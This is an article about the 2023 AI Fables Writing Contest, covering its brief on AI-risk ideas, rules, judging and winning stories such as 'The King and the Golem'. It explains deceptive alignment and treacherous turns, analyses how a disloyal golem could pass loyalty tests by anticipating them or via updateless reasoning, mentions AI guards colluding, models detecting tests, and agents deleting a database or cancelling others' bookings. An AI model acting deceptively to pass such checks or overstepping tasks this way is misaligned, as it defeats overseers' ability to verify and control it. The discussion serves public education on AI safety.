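# The AI Fables Writing Contest of 2023

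## What the contest wanted stories to teach

The AI Fables Writing Contest was a 2023 competition for short stories that help general readers understand the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The writer Damon Sasi, under his pen name Daystar Eld, announced it that July in *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* (2023), a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, the discussion sites of the effective altruism and rationalist communities. He offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500. According to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* (2023), the contest received between 33 and 40 submissions, depending on how one counts, and first place went to "The King and the Golem", a story about trust by the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

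The idea for the contest grew out of *AI Fables*, a March 2023 post by Bard (2023), a new LessWrong user whom others addressed as Adam. Bard asked which ideas about AI a fiction writer might try to convey, and said he would be excited to see more short stories "that could be read around a fire on a winter's night". He had worked out his own list of ideas in discussion with Elizabeth Garrett and Sasi, but doubted he would find much time to write such stories himself. Sasi replied that a writing competition might be a good way to get them.

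Sasi is a therapist who goes by Daystar Eld online, as he told John in the LessWrong interview *A therapist for people who think the world might end*. His best-known work is *Pokémon: The Origin of Species*, a web serial he has been writing for more than twelve years. It belongs to a genre its readers call rational fiction, in which the rules of the world stay consistent and characters make only the mistakes that their history and motives would explain.

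### Component ideas instead of conclusions

Bard started from *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 essay on Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The essay lists the messages Karnofsky most wanted people to hear, including that AI systems with the wrong goals could come into conflict with all humans, that AI could behave deceptively and so make evidence of its safety misleading, and that research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) does good.

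Bard wanted the stories to teach something smaller, the "nuts and bolts" from which readers could build their own conclusions, including that the danger is small. Technical ideas about how AI systems might behave therefore belonged on his list, but praise of alignment research did not. One of his reasons was that fiction works through details, even when it carries a large message. He also described himself as "allergic to propaganda", and added in a footnote that he was quite unsure how likely AI was to cause extinction, but much surer that the concepts were worth thinking about.

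Karnofsky was closer to this position than Bard's contrast suggests. He too disliked slogans, and asked communicators to bring people to the point where they could hold their own in a detailed argument. In Cold Takes he also gave a practical reason that Bard did not. He wrote that he had several times seen someone try to persuade a friend that AI will be powerful and that rushing to build it is dangerous. The friend took in only the first point, which is easier to grasp, and set out to help the right country build it first. A story that explains how the danger arises is less likely to backfire like this than one that only makes AI look powerful.

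Bard favoured fiction because conveying an intuition is different from conveying an idea. People have long practice in modelling other people, so they tend to picture an AI system as a sort of person. A story can go beyond stating that an artificial mind may be alien by putting human characters up against one. Sasi, who signed his comments as Damon, had a different reason. He thought that readers who share a character's experience learn something of what it is like to be that person, and that many people who worry about global catastrophe badly need better ways to live with the worry. Most fictional heroes struggle against the threat throughout the story, but real people who work on such problems spend most of their days among others who are unconcerned and find them a little odd. Sasi wanted at least one story about that.

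Neither man offered evidence that stories have these effects, and their two reasons conflict somewhat. Readers learn from human characters by sympathizing with them, but the same habit leads readers to mistake machines for humans. A writer who gives the golem a rich inner life may therefore serve Sasi's purpose while undermining Bard's.

### The five groups of ideas

For the July brief, Sasi reused Bard's four groups of ideas nearly word for word and added a fifth. He supplied no plots for them. One commenter said an accessible fable should avoid a phrase like "utility maximizer" and present a situation that makes the meaning clear. Each idea on the list suits that approach.

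**Basics of AI.** The only entry in this group is that neural networks are black boxes, though interpretability might help people see inside. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers. An automatic training process sets those numbers, and no programmer can simply read them to find out why the program gave a certain answer. Interpretability research tries to work this out. In a fable, a village might depend on a stone head whose advice about sowing is always right. A mason cuts a window into the skull and sees moving parts, but has to guess what they mean.

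On AI "psychology", Bard had written that AI systems are "likely to be alien in how they think". Sasi dropped the "likely" and added that even artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) would probably not value what people take for granted. A fable could illustrate this with a river spirit that rescues a drowning child and then rescues the child's hat with equal care.

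Two related theses from the theory of AI risk are orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a system may be brilliant without being kind or even sensible. A story could illustrate this with a dragon who has mastered every book of ethics but wishes only to count sand. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. A story could show this with three wizards who want a perfect song, a taller tower and a cure for hiccups, and who all begin by seizing the same silver mine.

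The group's remaining entry concerns agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach a goal. An AGI might be an agent, or it might only simulate agents, as a program that continues text can write a scheming character's lines without scheming itself. In practice, an AGI that only simulates agents may not be much safer. If a magic puppet theatre can stage any character the audience names, and the audience names a murderer, the puppet could still hurt someone if its knife is real.

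The brief is most technical on the potential dangers from AI, which include outer misalignment, where the goal given to a system differs from what its makers want. A common cause is reward misspecification, a scoring rule that gives points for the wrong thing. Bard noted that tales of djinni and golems already teach this, and commenters added more examples. One posted a scene from the web serial *Soul Bound* in which a genie, asked for a tasty sausage, delivers it through the asker's head. A more benevolent genie, told to maximise human happiness, fills the world with caged people on drug feeds. Another commenter offered a story told by US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton, in which a drone that earns points for destroying missile sites kills the operator who keeps withholding permission. Hamilton later explained that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it.

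Inner misalignment is harder to picture, and Bard specifically asked for a fable about it. It occurs when a system trained on one goal ends up pursuing another. The related term goal misgeneralisation describes a learned goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it when circumstances change. For example, a shepherd might praise his dog every night that the sheep are safe. On those nights the sheep have always been in the fold, so the dog learns to get them into the fold. When the fold catches fire one night, the dog drives the escaping sheep back in.

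In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well because it expects good behaviour to serve other goals later. The treacherous turn is the moment when such a system, now strong enough, stops behaving well. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky had already compared the people who test an AI system to Shakespeare's King Lear, who must decide how much power to hand each daughter when he has only seen how they treat him while he holds it. Karnofsky also saw that the idea is difficult to explain, because describing a machine as deceptive credits it with behaviour that people associate only with humans, and the worry can then sound like "lazy anthropomorphism".

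The last danger is recursive improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved version does the same. The speed of this process affects the "takeoff speed", the pace at which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and so affects how long people have to notice a mistake. *Soul Bound* also illustrates this danger, in a scene where a character tells the weakest of three genies to grow until it is as powerful as the strongest, and it swells slowly at first and then faster.

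**Broader context of potential risks.** A singleton is a single power with no rival. If a kingdom has one enchanted throne, its people worry about who will sit on it. A multipolar scenario has several powers, and the worry is war, as it would be if every castle had an enchanted sword. Arms races can produce results that no participant wanted. For example, two kings who both detest dragons may each hatch one because the other might.

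The last topic in the group is AI rights, which the brief treats as both a possible matter of justice and a hazard. Bard had warned that mistakenly giving rights to AI could make its behaviour harder to control. Sasi narrowed this warning to "non-sapient" AI and to society's ability to ensure safety. For example, a town might grant its talking clock the right never to be opened, a week before the clock begins to strike thirteen. The town would then face the hazard without having settled whether the clock deserved the right.

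**Psychology of existential risk.** Sasi added this group, which brings his comment from the spring into the brief. An existential risk, or X-risk, is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He asked for characters who take such risks seriously without being overwhelmed by dread, and for stories about social or cultural changes that might help people coordinate against them. A story of the first kind could follow a dike-keeper who inspects the sea wall every morning and still dances at her sister's wedding. One of the second kind could be about a fishing village that gives up its custom of mocking anyone who raises a false alarm.

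Sasi also welcomed stories that didn't use the listed ideas, provided they related to the risks of AGI and helped readers understand some aspect of the worlds they might end up in. One entrant submitted a story about using one AI to control another, which he said fitted none of the proposed ideas.

### The models, and the wish not to moralize

Sasi named Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Truer Love's Kiss" and Daniel Abraham's "The Cambist and Lord Iron" as examples of the "modern fables" he wanted. Neither story is about AI. He also mentioned *Black Mirror*, a British anthology series about technology, as a present-day counterpart to Aesop and the Grimms, but he was particularly interested in stories that "don't moralize at readers" and that help people understand the issues and come to terms with them emotionally.

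Bard's distinction between components and conclusions partly resolves the apparent contradiction of a fable without a moral. The dog in the burning fold can teach how a learned goal goes wrong without telling anyone what to think of AI companies. The distinction fits the fifth group less well, because a story about the cultural changes that "might be necessary" to face extinction already assumes a view of what people ought to do.

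Another commenter asked whether the world needed new stories, given two centuries of fiction about artificial minds since *Frankenstein*. He thought it probably did, because little of that fiction reflects the last ten or twenty years of thinking about AI safety. Sasi agreed that older work could still be useful and accepted existing stories as well.

### Do genie stories mislead?

The most familiar kind of AI fable drew the sharpest criticism. A commenter on *AI Fables* warned against "neutral-genie" stories, in which the AI does what someone asked for instead of what they wanted. The commenter admitted to having written one before deep learning (the training of large neural networks) took over the field, when it still seemed possible that humans would choose an AI's preferences. The commenter argued that nobody can now make a superintelligence want any particular thing in a way that lasts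 as it grows smarter, so a story about a badly worded wish prepares readers for a problem that people will never get far enough to have.

The writer was almost certainly Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, whose Harry Potter fan novel had first drawn Sasi to rational fiction. His *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a story of this type. A device named the Outcome Pump alters events to fit the user's description of a desired future. As a precaution, the designers add a Regret Button and set the machine to avoid any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach the button. Yudkowsky also makes the comment's argument under his own name. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that even a perfect test for good outcomes would not be enough, because "nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything".

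Another commenter defended genie stories because they show how much depends on getting the wish right. The commenter added that deep learning had not produced AGI and perhaps never would, and that if AGI did emerge from it, people might still be able to give it orders or preferences.

The disagreement about AI behind this exchange has continued. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, argued that large language models have made it easier to specify what people want, the difficulty that genie stories dramatise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds to the pessimistic view. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay criticising one of the book's central arguments, starts from the opposite expectation, that developers can control AI systems' motivations and options well enough to use the systems for safety work.

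More recently, Schneier and Raghavan defended the genie comparison in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), applying the old tales to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They cite an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database with all its backups, and another that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions differ from what the person meant.

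These agents are far from superintelligent, so the incidents don't affect Yudkowsky's main claim. They show that the gap between request and intention is a real fault in systems people use, so a fable about it teaches something true, but it misleads when it implies that better wording is the cure. In *Soul Bound*, the heroine gets her sausages by ordering the genie to learn what she would approve of, and the genie obeys. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to secure that obedience. Bard's request for a fable of inner misalignment answers part of the objection, although Yudkowsky does not think outer and inner misalignment can be cleanly separated. He does not object to fables as such, and Huntington (2026), a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists them among the book's methods.

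### Warnings and good futures

A commenter on the July announcement objected to the direction of the whole list, writing that so narrow a focus on extinction was like driving into the future while staring into the rear-view mirror. The commenter asked where the prizes were for fiction about the future people do want with AI and how to aim for it. Sasi answered that a writer can portray a good future and still teach something real about how AI works, or about the risks people overcame on the way there.

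His brief allowed for this, since it covered the "challenges or opportunities" of creating safe AI. But most of the entries on his list are challenges. Interpretability and better coordination are almost the only ones that describe something people might get right, and a writer who worked through the rest would naturally arrive at a warning. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had offered prizes of the kind the commenter had in mind, in a worldbuilding contest for futures in which AGI turned out well. Someone had recommended the contest to Bard in March, cautioning that it was "undoubtedly propaganda of some sort".

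## How the contest was run and judged

In his March 2023 comment under *AI Fables*, Sasi said he hoped to have a competition ready by late April or May. He opened it on 12 July. Writers who wanted a place at a writing retreat in Oxford had to enter by 1 September, and those who only wanted a prize had until the end of September. He described the three prizes as minimums, in case more donations came in, but he awarded the sums he had advertised.

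### Two deadlines

The date was earlier because the retreat was in September and Sasi had to choose his guests quickly. He planned to invite some of the authors to Oxford to refine their stories and discuss where to publish them. In *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* he warned that writers who entered sooner were more likely to get a decision in time for the retreat.

Nineteen stories appeared as public replies to the announcement, including one that its author later removed. Eleven of them arrived between 29 August and 1 September, which left Sasi a few weeks at most to read them, choose guests and get them to Oxford. A good story submitted in late August may therefore have had a poorer chance of earning an invitation than a weaker one submitted in July.

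Only two of the public entries came in after the retreat deadline. One was "The King and the Golem", which Ngo posted on 25 September. If 1 September had been the only deadline, the story, which went on to win, might not have been entered, although Ngo might have finished it sooner.

The two deadlines confused people. The summary at the top of Sasi's post gave only "Sept 1/Oct 1", and he explained the difference several paragraphs later. On 31 August a writer asked whether "by September 1st" included the day itself. Sasi replied within half an hour that it did. The writer saw the reply about seven hours later and said he probably wouldn't have finished if he had seen it earlier. On 16 September another entrant asked whether Sasi had extended the deadline. Sasi replied four days later that the overall deadline was 1 October, although he had originally asked for stories before that date.

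Sasi later reported that retreat participants had written about 21 more short stories and scripts. That is more than half the number of pieces the contest attracted, and it suggests that people used the retreat to start new work as well as to improve old work. Sasi did not say who attended, how many of them had entered the contest, or who paid. Without knowing the retreat's cost, outsiders can't tell whether it was a cheaper way to get stories than the prizes were.

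### What counted as an entry

Sasi asked for stories of about 6,000 words or less. He accepted longer ones, but said the judges would ignore everything after the first 6,000 words. The limit suited a short contest and kept the reading manageable. Forty entries at full length come to 240,000 words, or two to three novels. The limit put longer fables at a disadvantage if their meaning depended on the ending, which the judges would not have counted.

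The EA Forum held a broader Creative Writing Contest in 2021, for fiction and nonfiction about effective altruism, a movement to use evidence to help others as much as possible. Its organisers set no length limit but warned that a piece too long for one sitting was less likely to win. The EA Forum's index page, *Creative Writing Contest*, lists the 2021 winner as a 29-minute read. LessWrong's *Parables and Fables* lists Ngo's "The King and the Golem" as a five-minute read, so the 2023 length limit was no obstacle to him.

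The rules were even looser about how finished an entry had to be. Sasi accepted outlines as well as stories, promised not to penalise spelling or grammar mistakes, and asked writers to "show us the seed of a good story". He reasoned that writers could edit later, perhaps at the retreat, but needed a good idea from the start. One entrant submitted the first 1,200 words of an unfinished story about death, taxes and counterfeiting. The drawback is that a judge has to compare outlines with finished stories, and it is hard to make an outline engaging. The rule probably encouraged hesitant writers more than it helped any of them win.

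Entrants could post a link to a Google Doc under the announcement or send the story to Sasi privately. He offered the private option to people who wanted to stay anonymous or keep their first publication rights. Many magazines buy only stories that have never appeared in public, so a writer who posts one on a forum may lose the chance to sell it.

The 2021 contest had shown that a private entry option matters. Its organisers at first wanted every entry posted on the forum, but added a private form after commenters raised the problem of rights. Gertler (2021), in *Creative Writing Contest*, reported that some of the winners, including the first-prize winner, had used the form so that they could try to sell their work elsewhere if they lost. The first-prize story might never have been entered if the contest had accepted only public entries.

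Private entry made the contest look less active to other entrants. In July a writer with the username dr_s posted "Mirror, Mirror" and wondered why he saw so little participation. Sasi told him that several stories had already come in, all by private message. Dr_s then asked whether he could switch to private entry too. The thread was the only place where a new entrant could see what others were writing, and it would have looked even emptier if more people had switched.

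On the day of the announcement, Sasi confirmed that writers could enter more than once. He had also posted the announcement on LessWrong but could not edit that copy, so he left a comment there directing entrants to the EA Forum version.

He could only put the number of submissions between 33 and 40, perhaps because the rules were loose. One writer entered two stories in a single comment, another withdrew his, and a third added a sequel at the end of October, after the deadline. The $3,000 in prizes averaged between $75 and $91 per submission, or at most about a cent and a half per word for a story of the full 6,000 words. Most writers got nothing, so few can have entered mainly for the money.

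### Judging

A story had to teach something about the challenges or opportunities of creating safe AI, and it had to convey its ideas well and in an engaging way. Sasi did not say how a judge should choose between a gripping story with a hazy idea and a clear but dull one, although a contest for teaching stories is likely to get many of both. He would have had to decide this to write a scoring scheme. But a scheme might have been unnecessary, since a few people who have all read the same forty short pieces can agree on three prizes by talking.

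He published no such scheme and did not name the judges. He mostly wrote as "we" in the results, so he presumably did not judge alone. He also didn't say whether the judges knew who had written each story. Hiding this would have been difficult for the public entries, because each one appeared in the thread under its author's username, and Ngo had also published his on LessWrong under his own name. Unless someone gave the judges copies without names, a judge who knew Ngo's work on AI would have known whose fable it was.

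The organisers of the 2021 contest told entrants more about the judging. They named a panel of five: the journalist Kelsey Piper, the fiction writers Alicorn and Alexander Wales, Sasi, and Aaron Gertler, who ran the contest for the Centre for Effective Altruism. They also promised not to use votes or comments on the forum to choose a winner. They had far more money to give away, which makes it more important to be open about how winners are chosen.

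| | 2021 contest | 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised prizes | $22,000 | $3,000 |
| First prize | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Source of the money | Centre for Effective Altruism ($10,000), Owen Cotton-Barratt ($12,000) | Not stated |
| Judges | Five, named | Not named |
| Bonus for nominating someone else's winning story | $150 | None |
| Final deadline | 29 October | End of September |
| Results | 26 December | November |

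Wales took second place in 2023 and won $1,000. He and Sasi had known each other for years, and have co-hosted *Rationally Writing*, a podcast about the craft of rational fiction, since February 2016 (Daystar Eld and Wales, 2016). A later episode's guest was the writer Jamie Wahls, who co-wrote one of the 2023 contest's honourable mentions. In the episode's description, Sasi mentions a writing retreat that he and Wales had attended with other authors from the rationality community, which may or may not have been the one in Oxford.

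Sasi did not say how the judges handled these connections. He may have left the decision on Wales's story to others, or the judges may have read it without seeing his name. The connection is not evidence of favouritism. Few people write this sort of fiction well, most of them know one another, and a contest that excluded the organiser's acquaintances would have lost some of its strongest entrants. The same overlap had occurred in 2021, when a forum user entered one of Wales's stories in the contest that Wales was helping to judge. A sentence on the procedure would have prevented questions about favouritism. It was especially needed because Wales's 2023 story was not public when the results came out, so readers could not compare it with the others.

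It is also unclear who backed the contest. Sasi mentioned donations but did not name the donors. In an abstract hosted by the Australian National University, the scholar Baylee Brits credits the contest to the Centre for Effective Altruism, "in league with" LessWrong. Sasi did not say this in either of his posts. The Centre ran the 2021 contest, so Brits may have confused the two.

Sasi had planned to finish judging and pay the prizes in October. Entrants asked about the results on 20 October, 29 October and 2 November. On 3 November he apologised for the delay and said he had been "gathering and double-checking permissions", which was necessary because he had let people enter privately. The results came out later that month, about five weeks or slightly more after the deadline, compared with eight weeks in 2021.

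### New stories or old ones

The day after the contest opened, Geoffrey Miller, the commenter who had asked whether the world needed new stories about artificial minds, also suggested that someone publish a collection of the best existing short fiction on the subject instead.

Sasi replied that he and others had already discussed this. One idea was to approach authors, or whoever held the rights, and mix older stories with new ones in an anthology.

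Suitable stories already existed. In the comments on *AI Fables* in March, one writer had named nine of their own stories that touched on alignment, some only loosely. LessWrong lists fables by Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander that go back to 2009 and 2013. But the contest was a poor way to collect them. Entrants could nominate other people's stories, but no one did in the public thread. The 2021 organisers had offered $150 to anyone who nominated a winner and $50 for an honourable mention. At the higher rate, Sasi's $3,000 would have paid for twenty successful nominations, not counting any reprint fees to the authors.

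Older stories also cover some ideas much better than others. When Bard asked for fables in March, one commenter answered with King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the golem, which all concern wishes or orders that are carried out too literally. An anthology of existing work could easily cover outer misalignment. An editor would have had much less to choose from for inner misalignment, the subject on which Bard had specifically wanted a fable, so there was a stronger case for paying people to write something new.

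## How the winning stories carry their ideas

The winning story, Ngo's "The King and the Golem", comes close to the fable of inner misalignment that Bard had wanted. Ngo leaves open whether the golem has aims of its own, and the king has no way to find out. The king has everything he wants except trust, because anyone around him might be scheming for his throne. He promises riches to whoever brings him the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom.

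### The king's tests

A teacher brings her book of lessons. She argues that nobody can know the future, but that people can trust mathematics, chemistry and history. The king asks his scholars whether she is right, and each finds new errors in the book, because fallible people wrote it. A farmer brings a plow that he knows in every detail, but his confidence came from using it on one kind of ground. The king sends him to the richer fields near the palace, where the plow often sinks too far into the soil. A machine-learning system that works well in the conditions it learned in may likewise fail in others, a problem researchers call distributional shift.

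The next two subjects bring people. A merchant presents a sick old beggar who has no family and not long to live. The merchant will meet his every need until he dies, so the beggar seems to have nothing to gain from betraying him. The king asks the beggar how he became so poor, and hears about neighbours who refused to help, bandits who murdered his son, and the sickness that killed his wife as she worked in squalor. The king offers him revenge on all of them in return for denouncing the merchant. The beggar soon accepts, and the merchant's plan fails because he had considered only the motives he knew about.

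A mother brings her young daughter, whom she has raised to say only good words and do only good deeds, to the king. She admits that the girl has strayed once or twice, but says firm discipline corrected her. The king forbids anyone to discipline the child for a month, and by the end she is as wild as anyone in the palace. This scene is the one that most resembles how developers train an AI system. The mother saw her daughter behave well while the corrections continued and concluded that the girl was good at heart, but a child who had only learned to avoid punishment would have behaved the same way.

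An economist then offers a book of statistical tables. He says that individuals vary but large numbers of people follow laws. The king points to a place where the trend changed fifteen years earlier, and the economist gives a long explanation, which he admits he found only after the change. When the king offers a great reward for predicting the next change and a great penalty for getting it wrong, the economist leaves court that night.

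Last, a philosopher offers the king a mirror, since by the king's own standards only the king deserves trust. The king orders him whipped. The philosopher protests that this is unjust and will lose the king his subjects' loyalty. The king concedes that these arguments have merit, but asks why the only trustworthy person in the land should change his mind because of someone less trustworthy. The philosopher begs to take it all back. The ending shows that a ruler who trusts only himself can't use good advice even when he recognises it.

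The king decides to build what he could not find. Craftsmen make a golem, and scholars write all their knowledge on the scroll that brings it to life. For a year the king and many others give it instructions and record every mistake for correction, until months pass without anyone noticing one. The king tempts it with freedom, fame and fortune. He lets it go anywhere in the palace and tells it to act as it likes. Then he puts it to work in every kind of job in the city, and it makes the kingdom rich.

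These are the earlier tests on a larger scale. The temptations repeat the beggar's test, the run of the palace repeats the child's month without discipline, and the jobs in the city repeat the work with the plow in a new setting. The golem passes them all, but it could have understood what the king was looking for, which the child could hardly have done.

Scribes keep shrinking the writing in the golem's head to fit in more knowledge. The golem helps the scholars, and then the officers who enforce the king's laws. The king realises that it has become wiser than he is, and that he could no longer notice or stop a plot. He summons it to his garden and asks how he can be sure of its obedience. The golem suggests that he order it to set fire to the building while it stands inside. The king answers that it may expect him to call it out at the last minute. The golem agrees that an untrustworthy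 golem might use that trick, but says its instructions compel it otherwise. Neither the king nor his scribes can check this, because the instructions took many people many years to write. The king takes off his crown and holds it, and he and the golem stay there until dark.

The king has one advantage over a developer. People wrote every line of the scroll, unlike the numbers inside a neural network, so a patient enough reader could in principle follow it.

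### Why the offer to burn proves little

A calculation with invented numbers explains the king's doubt. Suppose he is 90% sure the golem is loyal, that a loyal golem always obeys the order to burn, and that a disloyal one, afraid of being destroyed, obeys only 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such golems, all 900 loyal ones would obey, and so would 20 of the 100 disloyal ones. A golem that obeys is therefore loyal in 900 cases out of 920, or about 98%.

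Now suppose that a disloyal golem foresees the reprieve and so always obeys. All 1,000 golems pass, 900 of them are loyal, and the king is still 90% sure. He has learned nothing from the test. The rule behind both results is that

odds of loyalty after the test = odds before × (chance that a loyal golem passes ÷ chance that a disloyal golem passes).

The odds start at 9 to 1. In the first case the king multiplies them by five and gets 45 to 1. In the second he multiplies them by one, so they stay at 9 to 1.

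The king learns something from the test only if the golem thinks it might really be destroyed. He could improve the test by being willing to let the golem burn. A disloyal golem that wanted to survive would then have a reason to refuse, but a loyal one would obey and he would lose it. He could also toss a coin to decide whether to call the golem out, which would destroy a loyal one half the time.

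The golem's good record has the same weakness. A golem that hopes to become the king's right hand has every reason to turn down smaller bribes along the way. This is deceptive alignment, and once the golem can guess what a test is for, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence of good motives.

Developers now face a version of the king's question. In a March review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, the evaluation group METR (2026) warned that alignment tests may be weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. The king loses that reassurance when the golem becomes wiser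 than he is.

### What readers objected to

Readers on LessWrong tried to solve the king's problem. One suggested that he build copies of the golem and put them in situations where they had to choose between saving themselves and saving others, without telling them it was a test, until he had seen enough cases to be confident. Someone replied that the golem might foresee this too, in which case the copies would sacrifice themselves until the king felt sure. The first reader answered that copies with different goals might not cooperate like that, and that some version of the plan did not seem hopeless.

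Both have a point. If the copies acted independently, and a disloyal one had a 20% chance of passing, three passes in a row would raise the king's odds that the golem is loyal from 9:1 to 1,125:1. But copies made from the same scroll are likely to reason alike, and if they all pass for the same hidden reason, a hundred passes provide no more evidence than one. The plan therefore works best against a golem that cares about its own survival, and worst against one with a goal its copies can pursue after it burns.

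Another reader thought that even a perfect simulation of the golem might not help if the golem followed updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the policy that works best across all the situations it might be in, including simulated ones. A disloyal golem could adopt the policy of always walking into the fire. After seeing the simulated golem obey, the king would have little reason to give the real order, so the golem would lose almost nothing by adopting this policy.

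The contest entry "The Black Knight's Gambit" rules out another solution, having one AI guard another. Its author explained in the comments on *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* that the two AIs might cooperate even if nobody can think how. Any remedy for that needs its own guard, and so on without end.

The longest objection was about fairness. A reader pointed out that people fail the king's standard too. They lie, they can't see into their own minds very well, and they fight back when cornered. No one expects a person to agree to die to prove their loyalty. Someone replied that society does hold very powerful systems, such as courts and governments, to high standards, including considerable internal transparency, and that the main question is whether AI belongs in that class. The first reader answered that judges must give reasons, but these may not be what moved them, and cited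 findings that judges are harsher on unattractive defendants and just before lunch. Another commenter noted that many such findings had not held up.

Even if they had, the reply would still be good. A court system doesn't depend on knowing what is in a judge's mind, because a higher court can overturn the verdict. But the king asks his question when nobody can overrule the golem. The objection is stronger as a complaint about how people might treat an AI system that has interests of its own, which the story does not discuss.

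One reader found the competition illogical because the king wouldn't need it if he could already tell who was trustworthy, and couldn't judge the entries if he couldn't. But a test doesn't require that much knowledge, since the king can see a plow sink without knowing what perfect trustworthiness looks like. Another reader's version of the objection is harder to answer. The king trusts other people throughout to guard his treasure and carry out his orders, and he relies on his servants for evidence about the golem's conduct in the palace.

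Several readers wanted to know what happened next. One complained that Ngo had stopped just short of a possible treacherous turn, and another answered that this was the point, since people today also have to decide without knowing whether one will come. The judges noticed that the story also hints at what people lose by trusting nothing at all. The king would have to give up the wealth the golem brings. The ending also allows for the view of a less sympathetic reader, who thought the king had swapped dangers he understood for ones he didn't, plus some economic gain.

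### The other prize stories

The text of Wales's second-place story, "The Oracle and the Agent", was not public, so this account relies on the judges' description. They liked how it showed that people easily defer to decisions better than their own. Each decision in the story is reasonable and does more good than harm, but small mistakes and inconsistencies in policy can still end in calamity. Ngo's king stops to ask whether he should let the golem keep its power, but people facing the danger the judges describe in Wales's story may never have such a moment.

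A series of good decisions can end badly. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each decision is worth making on average but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Someone who checked the decisions one by one would approve them all, but after a thousand decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

Third place went to two stories by dr_s, the commenter who had warned against the phrase "utility maximizer". The judges considered the two roughly tied. Both stories start from familiar kinds of tale.

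"The Tale of the Lion and the Boy" reworks old stories of children raised by animals. The judges called it an analogy for gaps in intelligence and for the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what one is thinking. In the comments on *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!*, the author described it as a general allegory of trying to manage a superintelligence to one's own advantage. These descriptions fit together well because anyone who hopes to profit from a much cleverer creature has to assume that they understand it, or that it understands them.

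The two accounts of "Mirror, Mirror" differ more. The judges praised it as a fun twist on a classic that explored "interpretability errors". When dr_s entered it, he wrote that it was mostly about orthogonality and the difficulties of alignment, and that people could already do most of what it relies on with the technology of the time. A story can be about both, for example if people misread a machine whose goals differ from theirs. But the two readings suggest different remedies. People need better tools for looking inside the mirror if the problem is that nobody can see what it is computing, but those tools would only give them warning if the problem is its goals. The judges may also have used "interpretability" loosely, to mean that the mirror misinterprets a request, which would make the story similar to the genie tales.

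### The honourable mentions

The judges picked three more pieces from a larger number they had enjoyed. One is a poem about strategies that look ineffectual at first but grow at very different rates. If one strategy gains 100 a day and another starts at 1 and doubles daily, the first leads by 900 to 512 after nine days, but the second leads by 1,024 to 1,000 after ten. This kind of growth is behind the worry about recursive improvement.

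The second is an illustrated rhyming fable, which the judges said demonstrated several fundamental parts of AI and the difficulties of interpretability. The third, "This is What Kills Us" by Jamie Wahls and Arthur Frost, is a series of short scripts that was not public when the results were announced. The judges found the scripts witty and said they showed how near-future AI tools might go from charming and useful to accidentally ending the world. They also liked Ron Fein's "The Curious Incident Aboard the Calibrius", which they called amusing, and Arjun Singh's "Lir", which they called creepy.

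### How firmly a fable fixes its lesson

Most of Ngo's readers, like the judges, took the story to be about the difficulty of verifying loyalty, though they disagreed about almost everything else in it. One wondered whether its real subject was a king who can't trust his own judgment. Ngo keeps readers close to the problem by having his characters discuss it. The king explains what is wrong with the fire test, and the golem agrees with him. Nobody tells the reader what the king should do, which applies Bard's distinction between components and conclusions and also meets Sasi's wish for stories that don't moralize.

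Leaving readers to work out the idea itself is riskier. The judges of "Mirror, Mirror" presumably read carefully and knew the list of topics, but they still named a different main subject than the author did. A reader commenting on another entry, "My husband says AGI is like a cat", praised the writing but was not sure of the moral. A third entrant took his fable down and published an essay, *De Dicto and De Se Reference Matters for Alignment*, to explain why the fable's situation was even more intractable than it looked.

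A familiar plot lets a writer start quickly, but it does not remove this risk, because readers of a story about a magic mirror already have ideas about what magic mirrors are for. A writer could find out which lesson readers take from a draft by asking a few people who have never heard of orthogonality what they think the story is about.

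## Whether the stories reached general readers

About seven hours after Sasi announced the contest, a commenter named michel worried that the stories would "stay in the EA blogosphere". Authors might write in a style that outsiders dislike, he thought, or nobody might make the effort to share the stories with people open to them. Sasi shared the concern and hoped to gather a good collection, then promote it through traditional publishing, audiobooks or animated stories on YouTube.

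The advice under *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* was mostly about getting stories to spread. Jackson Wagner, who had won prizes in the forum's 2021 contest and the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, said that even winning stories don't circulate much. He thought the real benefit would come from one story that spread far beyond the community, which is hard to achieve deliberately. He therefore suggested starting with something that had already spread, such as a popular essay or tweet, and polishing it, illustrating it or turning it into audio or video. He was doing this at Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that often adapts well-known essays. He still considered $3,000 a reasonable price for a chance at a widely read story.

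Geoffrey Miller said that when he tweeted about a video, he could count on at least a few hundred people watching it, but that fewer than ten would probably read a short story he tweeted about. This is only his impression from his own experience, but it implies a gap of at least twenty to one, which is more than better editing could make up. He suggested treating the entries as pitches for screenplays.

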